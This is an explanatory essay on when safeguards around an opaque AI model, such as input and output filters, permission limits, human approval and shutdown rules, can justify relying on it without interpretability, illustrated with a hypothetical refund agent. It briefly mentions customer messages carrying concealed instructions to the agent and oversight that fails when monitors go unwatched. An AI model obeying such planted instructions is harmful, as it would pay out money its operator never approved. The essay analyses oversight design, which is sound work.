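# When safeguards are enough without understanding the AI model

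## Two grounds for relying on an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. In most of today's models, the rules come from a training process that fits the model to large amounts of data, rather than from a programmer. A hospital, bank or government office that wants to use such a model needs some ground for relying on it. One ground is understanding how the model works well enough to expect it to behave. The other is safeguards, which are measures around the model that keep its failures within acceptable limits without requiring anyone to understand how it works.

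People understand little about how the most capable models work, so it is important to know when safeguards are enough without that understanding. The usual answer is that people must understand the bad outcomes in advance, and their trust in the system must not depend on knowing its inner workings.

### Why modern models are opaque

Some older language software was easy to understand. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of WordNet, a 1995 database in which people recorded by hand that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms and that a dog is a kind of animal. Anyone can look up an entry to see why WordNet links two words.

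A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has no such entries. It converts words into vectors (lists of numbers) and runs them through calculations that depend on its parameters, numerical values that training adjusts to improve the model's text predictions. After training on trillions of words, the parameters reflect a great deal about language and the world, for instance that "jelly" tends to follow "peanut butter and", or that a person who touches a stove may well scream. But nobody can point to the parameter that holds the fact about the stove, because the same parameters store many associations that are very hard to separate.

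So engineers know all the arithmetic in a model but still cannot explain what it does as a whole. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) repeats a comparison by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who likened the situation to flying 747s with the Wright brothers' grasp of aviation. The paper also claims that the useful abilities are the same as the unexplainable ones, since the rule-based "expert systems" of forty years ago already did whatever people could put into readable rules. That conclusion seems hasty, because the failure of expert systems shows only that people could not write the rules by hand. They might still one day be able to read them out of a trained model.

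A model is opaque, in the sense used here, if anyone with access can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody, including the developer, can follow the computation in between. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, instead applies the word to models whose owners keep the parameters secret. Owners can end that secrecy by publishing the parameters, but doing so doesn't remove the first kind of opacity.

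### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability means knowledge of a model's internal computation, and also the research that seeks this knowledge. ARI argues that with full interpretability, researchers could audit, debug and control a model precisely. For example, if a health chatbot reassured a patient who had described a serious symptom, engineers could trace what produced the reassurance and fix it, instead of changing the model's training and testing it again.

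Researchers can partly explain how AI models work. At Anthropic, they found an internal feature that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge whatever the prompt. ARI counts this as an unusually clean result. In other work, researchers labelled a feature "word starts with the letter S" and then found that it often failed to respond to the word "short". *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, still describes the available methods as giving only partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' higher abilities.

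Interpretability is a property of a model, while an explanation is a statement of reasons for one output. *Tracing the Data Trail* notes that the literature often conflates the two. A small decision tree is interpretable because a person can read its branches, but people produce explanations for models they cannot read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that humans also give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Under the strictest standard he considers, a model is transparent only if someone could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. By that standard, a sprawling decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

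The difference matters in practice because a chatbot's explanation of an answer may not match the computation that produced it. If a user asks why it gave an answer, the chatbot will produce a fluent reason, but it generates that reason by the same opaque process as the answer.

### What a safeguard is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a safeguard as any protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That definition is too broad here, because a trained refusal is produced by the model's opaque computation, so relying on it means relying on the model. In the narrower sense used here, a safeguard is a measure outside the model's own judgement that prevents, blocks, limits or reverses a harmful outcome. Many people call this a "guardrail".

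Imagine an online shop that hands its refund requests to an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through other software as well as write text. A customer sends a message. The agent reads it, looks up the order, and either returns the money through the shop's payment system or declines. The shop rents the model from a developer, and neither of them can follow its internal computation. The shop could still put these safeguards around it:

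- An input filter checks what reaches the model. It might hold back a customer's message that contains concealed instructions to the agent.
- An output filter checks what leaves the model, and might stop a reply that contains another customer's address.
- A permission limit restricts what the agent can do at all. The payment system could refuse to return more than the customer paid for the order, whatever the agent requests.
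- Human approval makes an action wait for a person, so that a refund above $200 goes out only after an employee has confirmed it.
- A shutdown rule stops the agent when something looks wrong, for example by cutting off its access to payments once refunds pass $5,000 in an hour.

These safeguards differ a good deal in how much judgement they require. The permission limit only compares two numbers, but the input filter has to detect a trick, and the employee has to stay alert through hours of requests that look reasonable. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidents and misuse but open to some attacks, and they warn that people who review automated decisions tend to scrutinise them too little.

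### Trust in reasoning and trust in behaviour

Philosophers distinguish trusting something from merely relying on it. A person who relies on a stool to hold her weight may be hurt if it collapses, but she has no reason to feel betrayed, because she never attributed intentions to it. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, take this distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier. They still use the word "trust" for AI because, they argue, people attribute intentions to AI models even though the models are tools. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, prefers to treat a model as a tool from the start.

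Who is right about the word matters less to the shop than when its confidence is deserved. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust requires a risk to the person who trusts and a stated "contract", meaning a particular behaviour the person expects the model to maintain. "The shop trusts the agent" is therefore incomplete, but "the shop trusts the agent not to refund orders that nobody placed" can turn out true or false. The trust is warranted if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. They propose testing this by changing the ability and seeing whether the trust changes too. Suppose the manager trusts the agent because its messages are polite, and the developer replaces the model with one that is equally polite but worse at keeping the contract. The manager's confidence stays the same, so it was not warranted even with the better model.

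Warranted trust can come about in two ways. Patients may trust a doctor because she backs her advice with respectable studies. This is trust in reasoning, or "intrinsic" trust. For an AI model, it requires that a person understands the model's true decision process and finds that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning. A layperson who reads a simple decision tree about a specialist matter does not gain this kind of trust, because they don't know what sound reasoning looks like in that field. Patients may also trust the doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. This is trust in behaviour, or "extrinsic" trust, and it is only as good as the evaluation of that behaviour.

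Showing people a model's reasoning can lead them to trust it when they shouldn't, so trust in reasoning is not necessarily the safer of the two grounds. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) describes experiments in which Microsoft Research asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's calculations and others saw only its prediction. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, those who had seen the calculations were more likely to accept the model's mistaken price. The experiments tested ordinary users with a simple model, so they provide little evidence about what a trained auditor could do with real insight into a large one. They do suggest that showing people a model's workings is no substitute for checking its results.

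Trust based on a system's behaviour can also be misplaced. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who got aggressive treatment, it would have withheld the care that kept the asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have missed the problem, because those records would have shown the same pattern. Someone could have caught the error without examining the model's workings by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but only if they had already thought to check asthma.

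With a permission limit, the shop no longer has to trust the agent never to request an absurd refund, only the whole arrangement never to pay one. The limit, unlike the model, is a rule that an engineer can read in a minute. The shop can therefore have trust in reasoning for the limit and make do with trust in behaviour for the model. Much of the appeal of safeguards comes from being able to split trust this way, and that appeal weakens when the safeguard is itself hard to read.

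### From two exemptions to two conditions

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) appears to contain the earliest clear statement that people can sometimes do without interpretability. The passage is also in the paper's first version, *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017). Lipton had come close a year before, when he remarked that if trust were simply confidence in a model's performance, an accurate enough model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. But he offered that as one of several possible meanings of trust, while Doshi-Velez and Kim stated their claim as their own view.

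Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that an explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real applications, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, but they do not say which condition each one meets. Ad servers fit the first, since a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. Collision avoidance can only qualify through study and validation, because a mid-air collision can kill hundreds of people. Postal code sorting could qualify under either condition. All three are fairly easy cases because each system does one narrow job, whereas the refund agent has to deal with anything a customer can type. Where neither condition holds, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability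 is needed because the problem statement is incomplete, meaning that the designers have not managed to write down everything they want from the system.

Medicine is a more serious example of the validation exemption. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. They prescribe them because randomised trials have shown a benefit, and Shah thinks careful testing can do the same for an AI model that helps clinicians.

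Doshi-Velez and Kim's passage does not mention safeguards, but the two conditions can be derived from its exemptions in a few steps. A safeguard can make a consequence smaller. Without a limit on payments, a fault in the refund agent might empty an account, but with one it costs the shop the price of an order. By setting the limit, the shop has in effect created its own low-consequence exemption. It could do so only because somebody had thought of the harm beforehand, so one condition is that people understand the bad outcomes in advance. The validation exemption works only where a good record can be enough to justify trust, so the other condition is that trust must not depend on the internals. Both conditions must hold together, whereas either of Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemptions is enough on its own.

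Both conditions must hold, because a system can meet one and fail the other. For example, a bank that lets a model refuse loans knows in advance that the model may turn away people who would have repaid, and that it may do so more often for one racial group than for another. Yet Shah, who accepts testing as enough for much of medicine, wants the law to require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a loan, bail or a job interview, to ensure that the decision is fair. Even though people understand the harm, trust still depends on how the model reached its decision.

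Engineers could judge word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software, by whether they improved a search engine or a translation, without understanding the numbers inside them. But some embeddings carried gender bias from the text they were built from. As Doshi-Velez and Kim observe, nobody had intended this bias, and people noticed it only afterward. An engineer cannot build a filter for a harm she has not thought of, and a test of translation quality will not alert her to it.

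The refund agent seems to meet both conditions for payments. The shop can name the main harm, paying people who are not owed money, and can check the agent against its own ledgers without examining the model. But the agent also writes to customers and may promise them things the shop never meant to offer, and some of the people it turns down will want to know why.

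## Harms that can be listed and detected in advance

"Understanding the bad outcomes in advance" is too vague for the online shop to apply to its refund agent. An employee who worries that the agent "might treat people badly" has foreseen something, but an engineer can't build a safeguard from that. The condition becomes usable if it means that a harm passes five tests:

- People can name it precisely enough to agree, in a given case, on whether it happened.
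- They know the route from the model's output to the damage.
- A check can recognise it before the damage occurs.
- Its size has a limit.
- Someone can stop it or reverse it.

### What goes wrong when a harm fails a test

When the pandemic stopped school exams, the UK government used an algorithm to set pupils' grades. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, describes the result in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. The algorithm gave most weight to each school's grades from earlier years, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did poorly. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. Nobody checked for the harm because nobody had identified it in advance. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences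 if it had.

People can sometimes name a harm but disagree about how it happens. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), an article on AI regulation, describes a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl. Algorithms had recommended content about suicide and self-harm to her, but it is hard to establish the exact causes in a single case. A company that doesn't know whether the danger lies in particular posts or in months of exposure doesn't know what to block. Discrimination can also happen in unexpected ways. If a regulator forbids a model to use race as an input, the model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race.

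Even when a harm and the way it happens are known in advance, as with a car hitting a pedestrian, safeguards may not detect the danger in time. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, or whether their paths would meet. The human operator, who was meant to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

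Limits on the size of a harm have to cover the whole system. One robotaxi stuck in the road is a nuisance, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists several incidents in which many were stranded at once. In one case, the apparent cause was a phone network overloaded by a concert, and Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake. The refund shop has the same problem if it caps each refund but not the total.

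Stopping a system can also do damage. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Such cases can arise because a vehicle stops when it cannot handle a situation safely. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, but a safety measure should not block fire engines. Stopping is less risky for the shop, because a paused refund does little harm and an employee can reopen a refused one.

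### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location. The estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be and plan accordingly.

The shop's error rate is uncertain in the same way. If employees audit 400 random refunds and find 8 wrong ones, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%, and a larger audit would narrow the range. But if the audit form has no question about promises the agent made to customers, the shop could audit every refund and still not learn how often the agent makes such promises.

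Doshi-Velez and Kim find such gaps in several places. Engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. A bank may want fair loan decisions but be unable to reduce fairness to a formula. A clinical system may optimise for cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Even where designers can state two goals exactly, such as privacy and accurate prediction, they may not know how much of one they must give up for the other. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, arguing that any translation of human aims into a model's objective is necessarily incomplete. They also argue that training a model harder on a flawed objective only refines the flaw and does not correct it.

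Explanations can help because they make the effects of a gap visible. A doctor who learns that the clinical system chose a treatment on cholesterol alone may realise that it does not take adherence into account. This works only if the reader spots what is missing, and Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to make such effects visible. Coyle is more sceptical, because explanation cannot settle a conflict between aims that politicians left unresolved. The exam grades partly support both views. People could see what had gone wrong once the government published the algorithm, but the results had already caused an uproar without any explanation.

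### How engineers look for hazards

Safety engineers have had methods for finding unlisted hazards since the 1950s. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) describes some that work backward from a bad event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and others that work forward from the failure of a part to its effects. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), focuses on how the parts of a system control one another. This suits AI because a model can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out.

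Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, break STPA into four steps. For the refund agent they might look like this:

1. List everyone with a stake in the system, what each could lose, and the conditions that could lead to the loss. The shop could lose money if the agent can refund an order twice. Turn that hazard into a constraint: no order receives more than one full refund.
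2. Work out who or what enforces each constraint, such as the payment system or an employee. A constraint that nobody enforces needs a new safeguard.
3. Take each enforcing action and ask what happens if it is absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. An employee's approval is useless if it comes after the money has gone.
4. Ask why that could happen. Perhaps the payment system approves any request that has waited an hour. Change the design, then repeat the analysis.

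Hong and colleagues tried this on a chatbot app that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to do much of the listing. They found 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Listing the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some were obvious, but the researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of others, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. The later steps exposed a flaw in a safeguard they had just designed, a dashboard for monitoring the app. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at it, or keep looking once the alerts became tiresome.

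They conclude that many "unintended consequences" are ones that nobody looked for. That is a good answer to developers who say nobody could have known. Their paper is weaker evidence that the method finds most of the important hazards, because it is a position paper with one worked example, and a list of 1,159 hazards doesn't show how many were missed. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) cites earlier work that questions the usefulness of some of these methods and suggests that regulation, more than evidence, drives their use.

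Using a language model to write the list of harms also adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers can't list every situation a car will meet on the road, so they have had to decide what to do about the ones they miss. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off such a mistake a triggering condition, and notes that the problem is particularly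 relevant to machine learning.

The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly, and change the design if the risk is too high. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. They might vary the traffic and weather at random to look for hazardous scenarios, and any they find become known. The number of unknown scenarios matters less than how often they occur and how much harm they cause. Before release, the manufacturer must also plan how to monitor its cars on the road, because new hazards may appear and conditions may change.

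The acceptable level of risk depends on the case. One example in the standard derives an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

This approach lets engineers measure dangers they have not listed. If they drive far enough on representative roads and count the crashes, the total will include crashes with causes nobody foresaw. But this works because everyone already knows what a crash is, and only the causes are unknown. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard generally assumes losses will come mainly from crashes. A test team that counted only crashes would miss other harms, such as a fire engine arriving late.

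ISO also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so the standard offers the shop little help with customers who try to trick the agent. ISO does not intend the standard for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted validation methods. This exclusion resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for well-studied problems.

### Why nobody can prove a list complete

No one can test every input. Customers using only 10,000 different words could write 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of 20 words. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that someone who could examine every output might still fail to recognise some of the bad ones.

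Engineers can prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, but *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that this doesn't guarantee safety if the design model they verified omits a dangerous scenario. They can only include scenarios they know about or manage to discover. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) notes that a system may also later have to operate in an environment, or alongside other systems, that nobody considered. The shop's list could be out of date as soon as the developer updates the rented model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards match the AI model's actual capabilities at all times, which means that someone has to repeat the analysis when those capabilities change.

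An incomplete list of causes matters less when every route to a harm passes through one point. The agent might overpay because of a trick, a misread order number or something nobody has imagined, but the money can leave only through the payment system, so a limit there works whatever the cause. The shop then needs a complete list of the channels through which the agent can lose it money, rather than a complete list of causes. That list is far shorter, though the shop could still miss one, such as the agent's ability to issue discount codes.

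### Sorting the refund agent's harms

An overpayment passes all five tests. The ledger records what the customer paid, and the payment system can compare the refund with that amount before sending it. The caps limit the loss, and the shop may be able to recover the money. Checking each transaction on its own is enough, but this catches only errors that the ledger reveals. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, a refund for the correct amount is still wrong. The shop can consult delivery records or accept a certain amount of fraud, as shops did before AI.

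Unequal treatment is harder to detect. Suppose the agent approves 80% of refund requests written in fluent English and 70% of equally good requests written in broken English. Each refusal may come with a plausible reason, and no single transaction shows that a better-written request would have succeeded, so someone has to compare the groups over many cases. A gap of ten percentage points could easily arise by chance with 20 requests from each group, but rarely would with 1,000 from each. By then, about 100 people have lost refunds they should have had, so the shop also has to reopen the refusals. To make the comparison, the shop has to know which customers belong to which group and which requests were equally good.

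Koopman and Widen give an example from San Francisco, where 11 of the fire department's 74 reports about robotaxis came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody could have seen that pattern in a single report. Even the count of 11 has to be interpreted carefully, because the district is also among the city's busiest for emergency calls, which gives robotaxis more chances to get in the way.

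Some harms are not on anyone's list. Suppose the agent refuses a refund for a faulty heater and explains how to repair it, and a customer gets an electric shock while following the instructions. The payment limit does not apply because no payment leaves the shop. The output filter lets the reply through because it contains no other customer's address, and refusal rates look normal. The example is a little artificial, since a shop that reads it can add repair advice to its list. Before that, the shop would most likely learn of the problem from a complaint, or from an employee who read a sample of conversations without a checklist. Coglianese and Crum recommend channels for such reports and cite the US aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots.

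### Fixed rules and managed oversight

The refund agent does one job in one shop, whereas a regulator may have to write rules for thousands of uses. Coglianese and Crum think regulators should not rely mainly on "guardrails", by which they mean fixed legal rules such as bans and mandatory design standards, rather than filters around a model. Regulators can write such rules well when products are similar and people understand what causes the harm. But AI products drive cars, recommend videos and screen for cancer, and developers keep changing them. People can use a single language model for almost anything they think to ask. A fixed rule can also backfire. For example, a ban on racial data may stop a developer from discovering that its model discriminates by postcode.

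Coglianese and Crum propose that the law put AI on a "leash" instead. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, each firm must write a plan for identifying its own risks, carry it out, check the results and correct what went wrong. Auditors can then inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing before the Arizona crash. They also cite evidence that toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan for prevention, and that foodborne illness fell after regulators required food safety plans.

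That evidence is encouraging, but people in those industries had a fairly good idea of what to measure. A firm looking for hidden harms from AI has to use the same hazard analysis as everyone else, with the same gaps. The leash adds an obligation to keep looking. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" unless regulators keep watch.

A good reply to their case against fixed limits is that a model can have many different uses without each use being broad. They concede much of this. They accept that regulators could hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same performance test as any other brake. They also allow specific rules for well-specified risks, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to commit self-harm. The shop can narrow its own use by setting operating limits, meaning the tasks, users, inputs and conditions for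 which it approves the agent. If the agent can only look up orders and request refunds, the shop has far fewer harms to anticipate.

Someone still has to enforce those limits. Koopman and Widen note that engineers have often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who decides that the weather is too bad to fly. Without a driver, the car itself must avoid conditions it was not designed for, and respond safely if it ends up in them anyway. The shop can easily keep the agent's payments within limits, but its conversations are harder to limit because customers can type anything.

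Filters have particular trouble with conversation. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski (2026) argue that filters catch predefined categories of bad content but miss harm that depends on context. A chatbot can discriminate, or give plausible but wrong financial advice, without using any forbidden words. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor that stands to gain if companies decide that filters are not enough, and they offer no measurements. Their reasoning is sound for filters but does not apply to a payment limit, which works the same way whatever the conversation was about.

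The agent's unwanted promises are a good example of this. "We'll make this right" is a courtesy after a complaint about slow delivery, but it comes close to a commitment after a customer has asked for $300 back. A filter that searches for forbidden phrases would treat both cases alike. The shop could avoid the problem by having the agent choose from a few dozen replies written by employees, but customers would find the agent much less helpful.

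## Trust built on tests and track record

Safeguards can replace understanding only if people can trust the system without knowing how the model works inside. That trust must then be based entirely on outside evidence from tests, trials, field records and audits. Several philosophers argue that such evidence is enough, and they take most of their examples from medicine.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

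Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs to defend opaque AI in medicine, in an argument that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarise and then dispute in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. London argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Because a less accurate model puts patients at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show benefits that outweigh the risk. A study with citizens' juries gives his view some support, since participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

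A plausible explanation can also do harm. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. They had good reasons for believing this, and only clinical trials showed that it was false.

These examples support less than they first seem to. A drug trial compares how patients fare with and without the drug, but developers often test a diagnostic model by checking how many of its answers are right on stored records. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't automatically make anyone healthier, because doctors may ignore or misread it. In 2023 they described a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical models had benefited patients.

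London largely accepts this. He wants hospitals to compare a model with standard care in trials before they adopt it, and to use it only for the task it has passed. He thinks this rule also covers the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk, since nobody had validated its scores for deciding who needed treatment.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a drug such as aspirin has a constant mechanism, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed algorithm can go out of date. They imagine a model that has learned to diagnose serious cancer, in doubtful cases, when the patient lives near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but five years later the model is still sending people from that area for surgery. The hospital would struggle to notice, because once a surgeon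 has removed a tumour, nobody can see whether it would have become a threat. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on a single trial indefinitely.

### Reliable processes

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general already apply this theory to machine learning without realising it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it deliberately. They imagine a model that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is right, although nobody can follow the calculation, because the model is reliable and gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

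- Verification and validation: developers compare the model's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects something real or only an accident of how they built the model.
- Track record: people look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the model and its results.

Being reliable "most of the time" is a weak standard for chemotherapy. The formal definition that Durán and Jongsma adopt is also weak, since it requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been lucky so far. A model could meet this definition and still give one patient in fifty the wrong dose. The theory explains how a track record can justify a belief, but the hospital has to decide how good the record must be.

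Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot provide the grounds for trusting a model. Suppose a hospital's doctors cannot follow how a model detects skin cancer, so the hospital adds a second program that explains the first by highlighting parts of the photograph. The doctors now need a reason to believe that the highlights reflect what the model did. But the second program is opaque too, so they would need a third to explain it, and so on. This is a good argument against separate explanation programs, but it doesn't apply to a model with so few rules that a doctor can read them all.

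Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about whether establishing reliability requires transparency. Their main claim is that it does not, but Véliz and colleagues noticed a passage in which they call transparency necessary. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma restate the main claim and add that their list of evidence is open to additions. They do not rank the items, so they give no advice on which evidence a hospital should believe if its model has an excellent track record but does badly in robustness analysis.

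Believing a model's result is different from deciding how to act on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the model, and its track record cannot show which of them is right.

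### Whether interpretability is the right goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that people should demand interpretability for its own sake. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her two reasons. The concept is unclear, and people mostly want interpretability as a means to goals such as fairness or privacy, which they could pursue directly. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, could compare its decisions for similar applicants from different groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into models' internal computation, quotes Krishnan's complaint that the focus on interpretability treats "one possible solution as the problem itself". The review recommends that researchers compare interpretability with other methods wherever safety is at stake. Some critics say that the field has often skipped this comparison and judged its tools only against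 each other.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They say interpretability may be valuable in itself, and may also be an all-purpose means, like money. Few people want money for its own sake, but it would be odd to tell someone to forget about money and concentrate on what they want to buy.

The comparison with money shows that Krishnan's argument depends on people being able to state each goal without mentioning interpretability. The online shop can do that for unequal refunds and then measure them, but not for a harm nobody has thought of, such as the dangerous repair advice, where a general-purpose way of looking inside the model would be most useful. Her argument is therefore most convincing when people already understand the bad outcomes.

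Shen makes a bolder claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen first distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, people don't know the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At the third, they can run it on any input, and at the fourth, they can also see how it works. For Shen, people must be able to check a trust contract by running the model on a given range of inputs. Anyone with the third level of access can do this, so they don't need to see how the model works.

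Shen argues that looking inside a system is not sufficient either, because understanding does not scale to large systems. A programmer may trust ten lines of code after reading them, but nobody would release a large program without testing it. With some programs, the only way to find out how they behave is to run them.

The first half of the argument depends heavily on its definitions, because if trust concerns only measurable behaviour, measuring behaviour must be enough. Shen admits that some ethical principles are hard to put in measurable terms, and thinks people should try harder to do so. The argument also treats a model as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output once any random numbers are fixed. This assumption is reasonable for one version of a model, but a shop that rents its model may not control when the version changes.

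A more serious difficulty is getting the right inputs. People can estimate how a model will behave if they have samples from the conditions in which they will use it. Without those samples, Shen says, they have to infer its behavior from other evidence, and may be wrong. Shen also concedes that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data required and help when the contract is vague. The remaining claim is that people can, in principle, trust an opaque model. This is useful against anyone who says nobody ever can, but it doesn't help the shop work out how much testing it can afford.

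### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares Durán and Jongsma's distrust of explanation programs but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should use a model they can read from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation matching the model perfectly would make the model redundant, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody knows in which cases.

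London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. US courts use a commercial product called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three rules:

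- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person of any age with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate. The longer form also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, Rudin notes, more than half of the forms will contain an error. (For 130 entries the figure is about 73%.)

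COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, because Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore evidence against secrecy at least as much as against complexity. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its source, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm.

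Rudin proposes a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Both proposals seem sensible for bail or credit decisions, and both rely on outside evidence, since somebody has to test the models to compare their performance.

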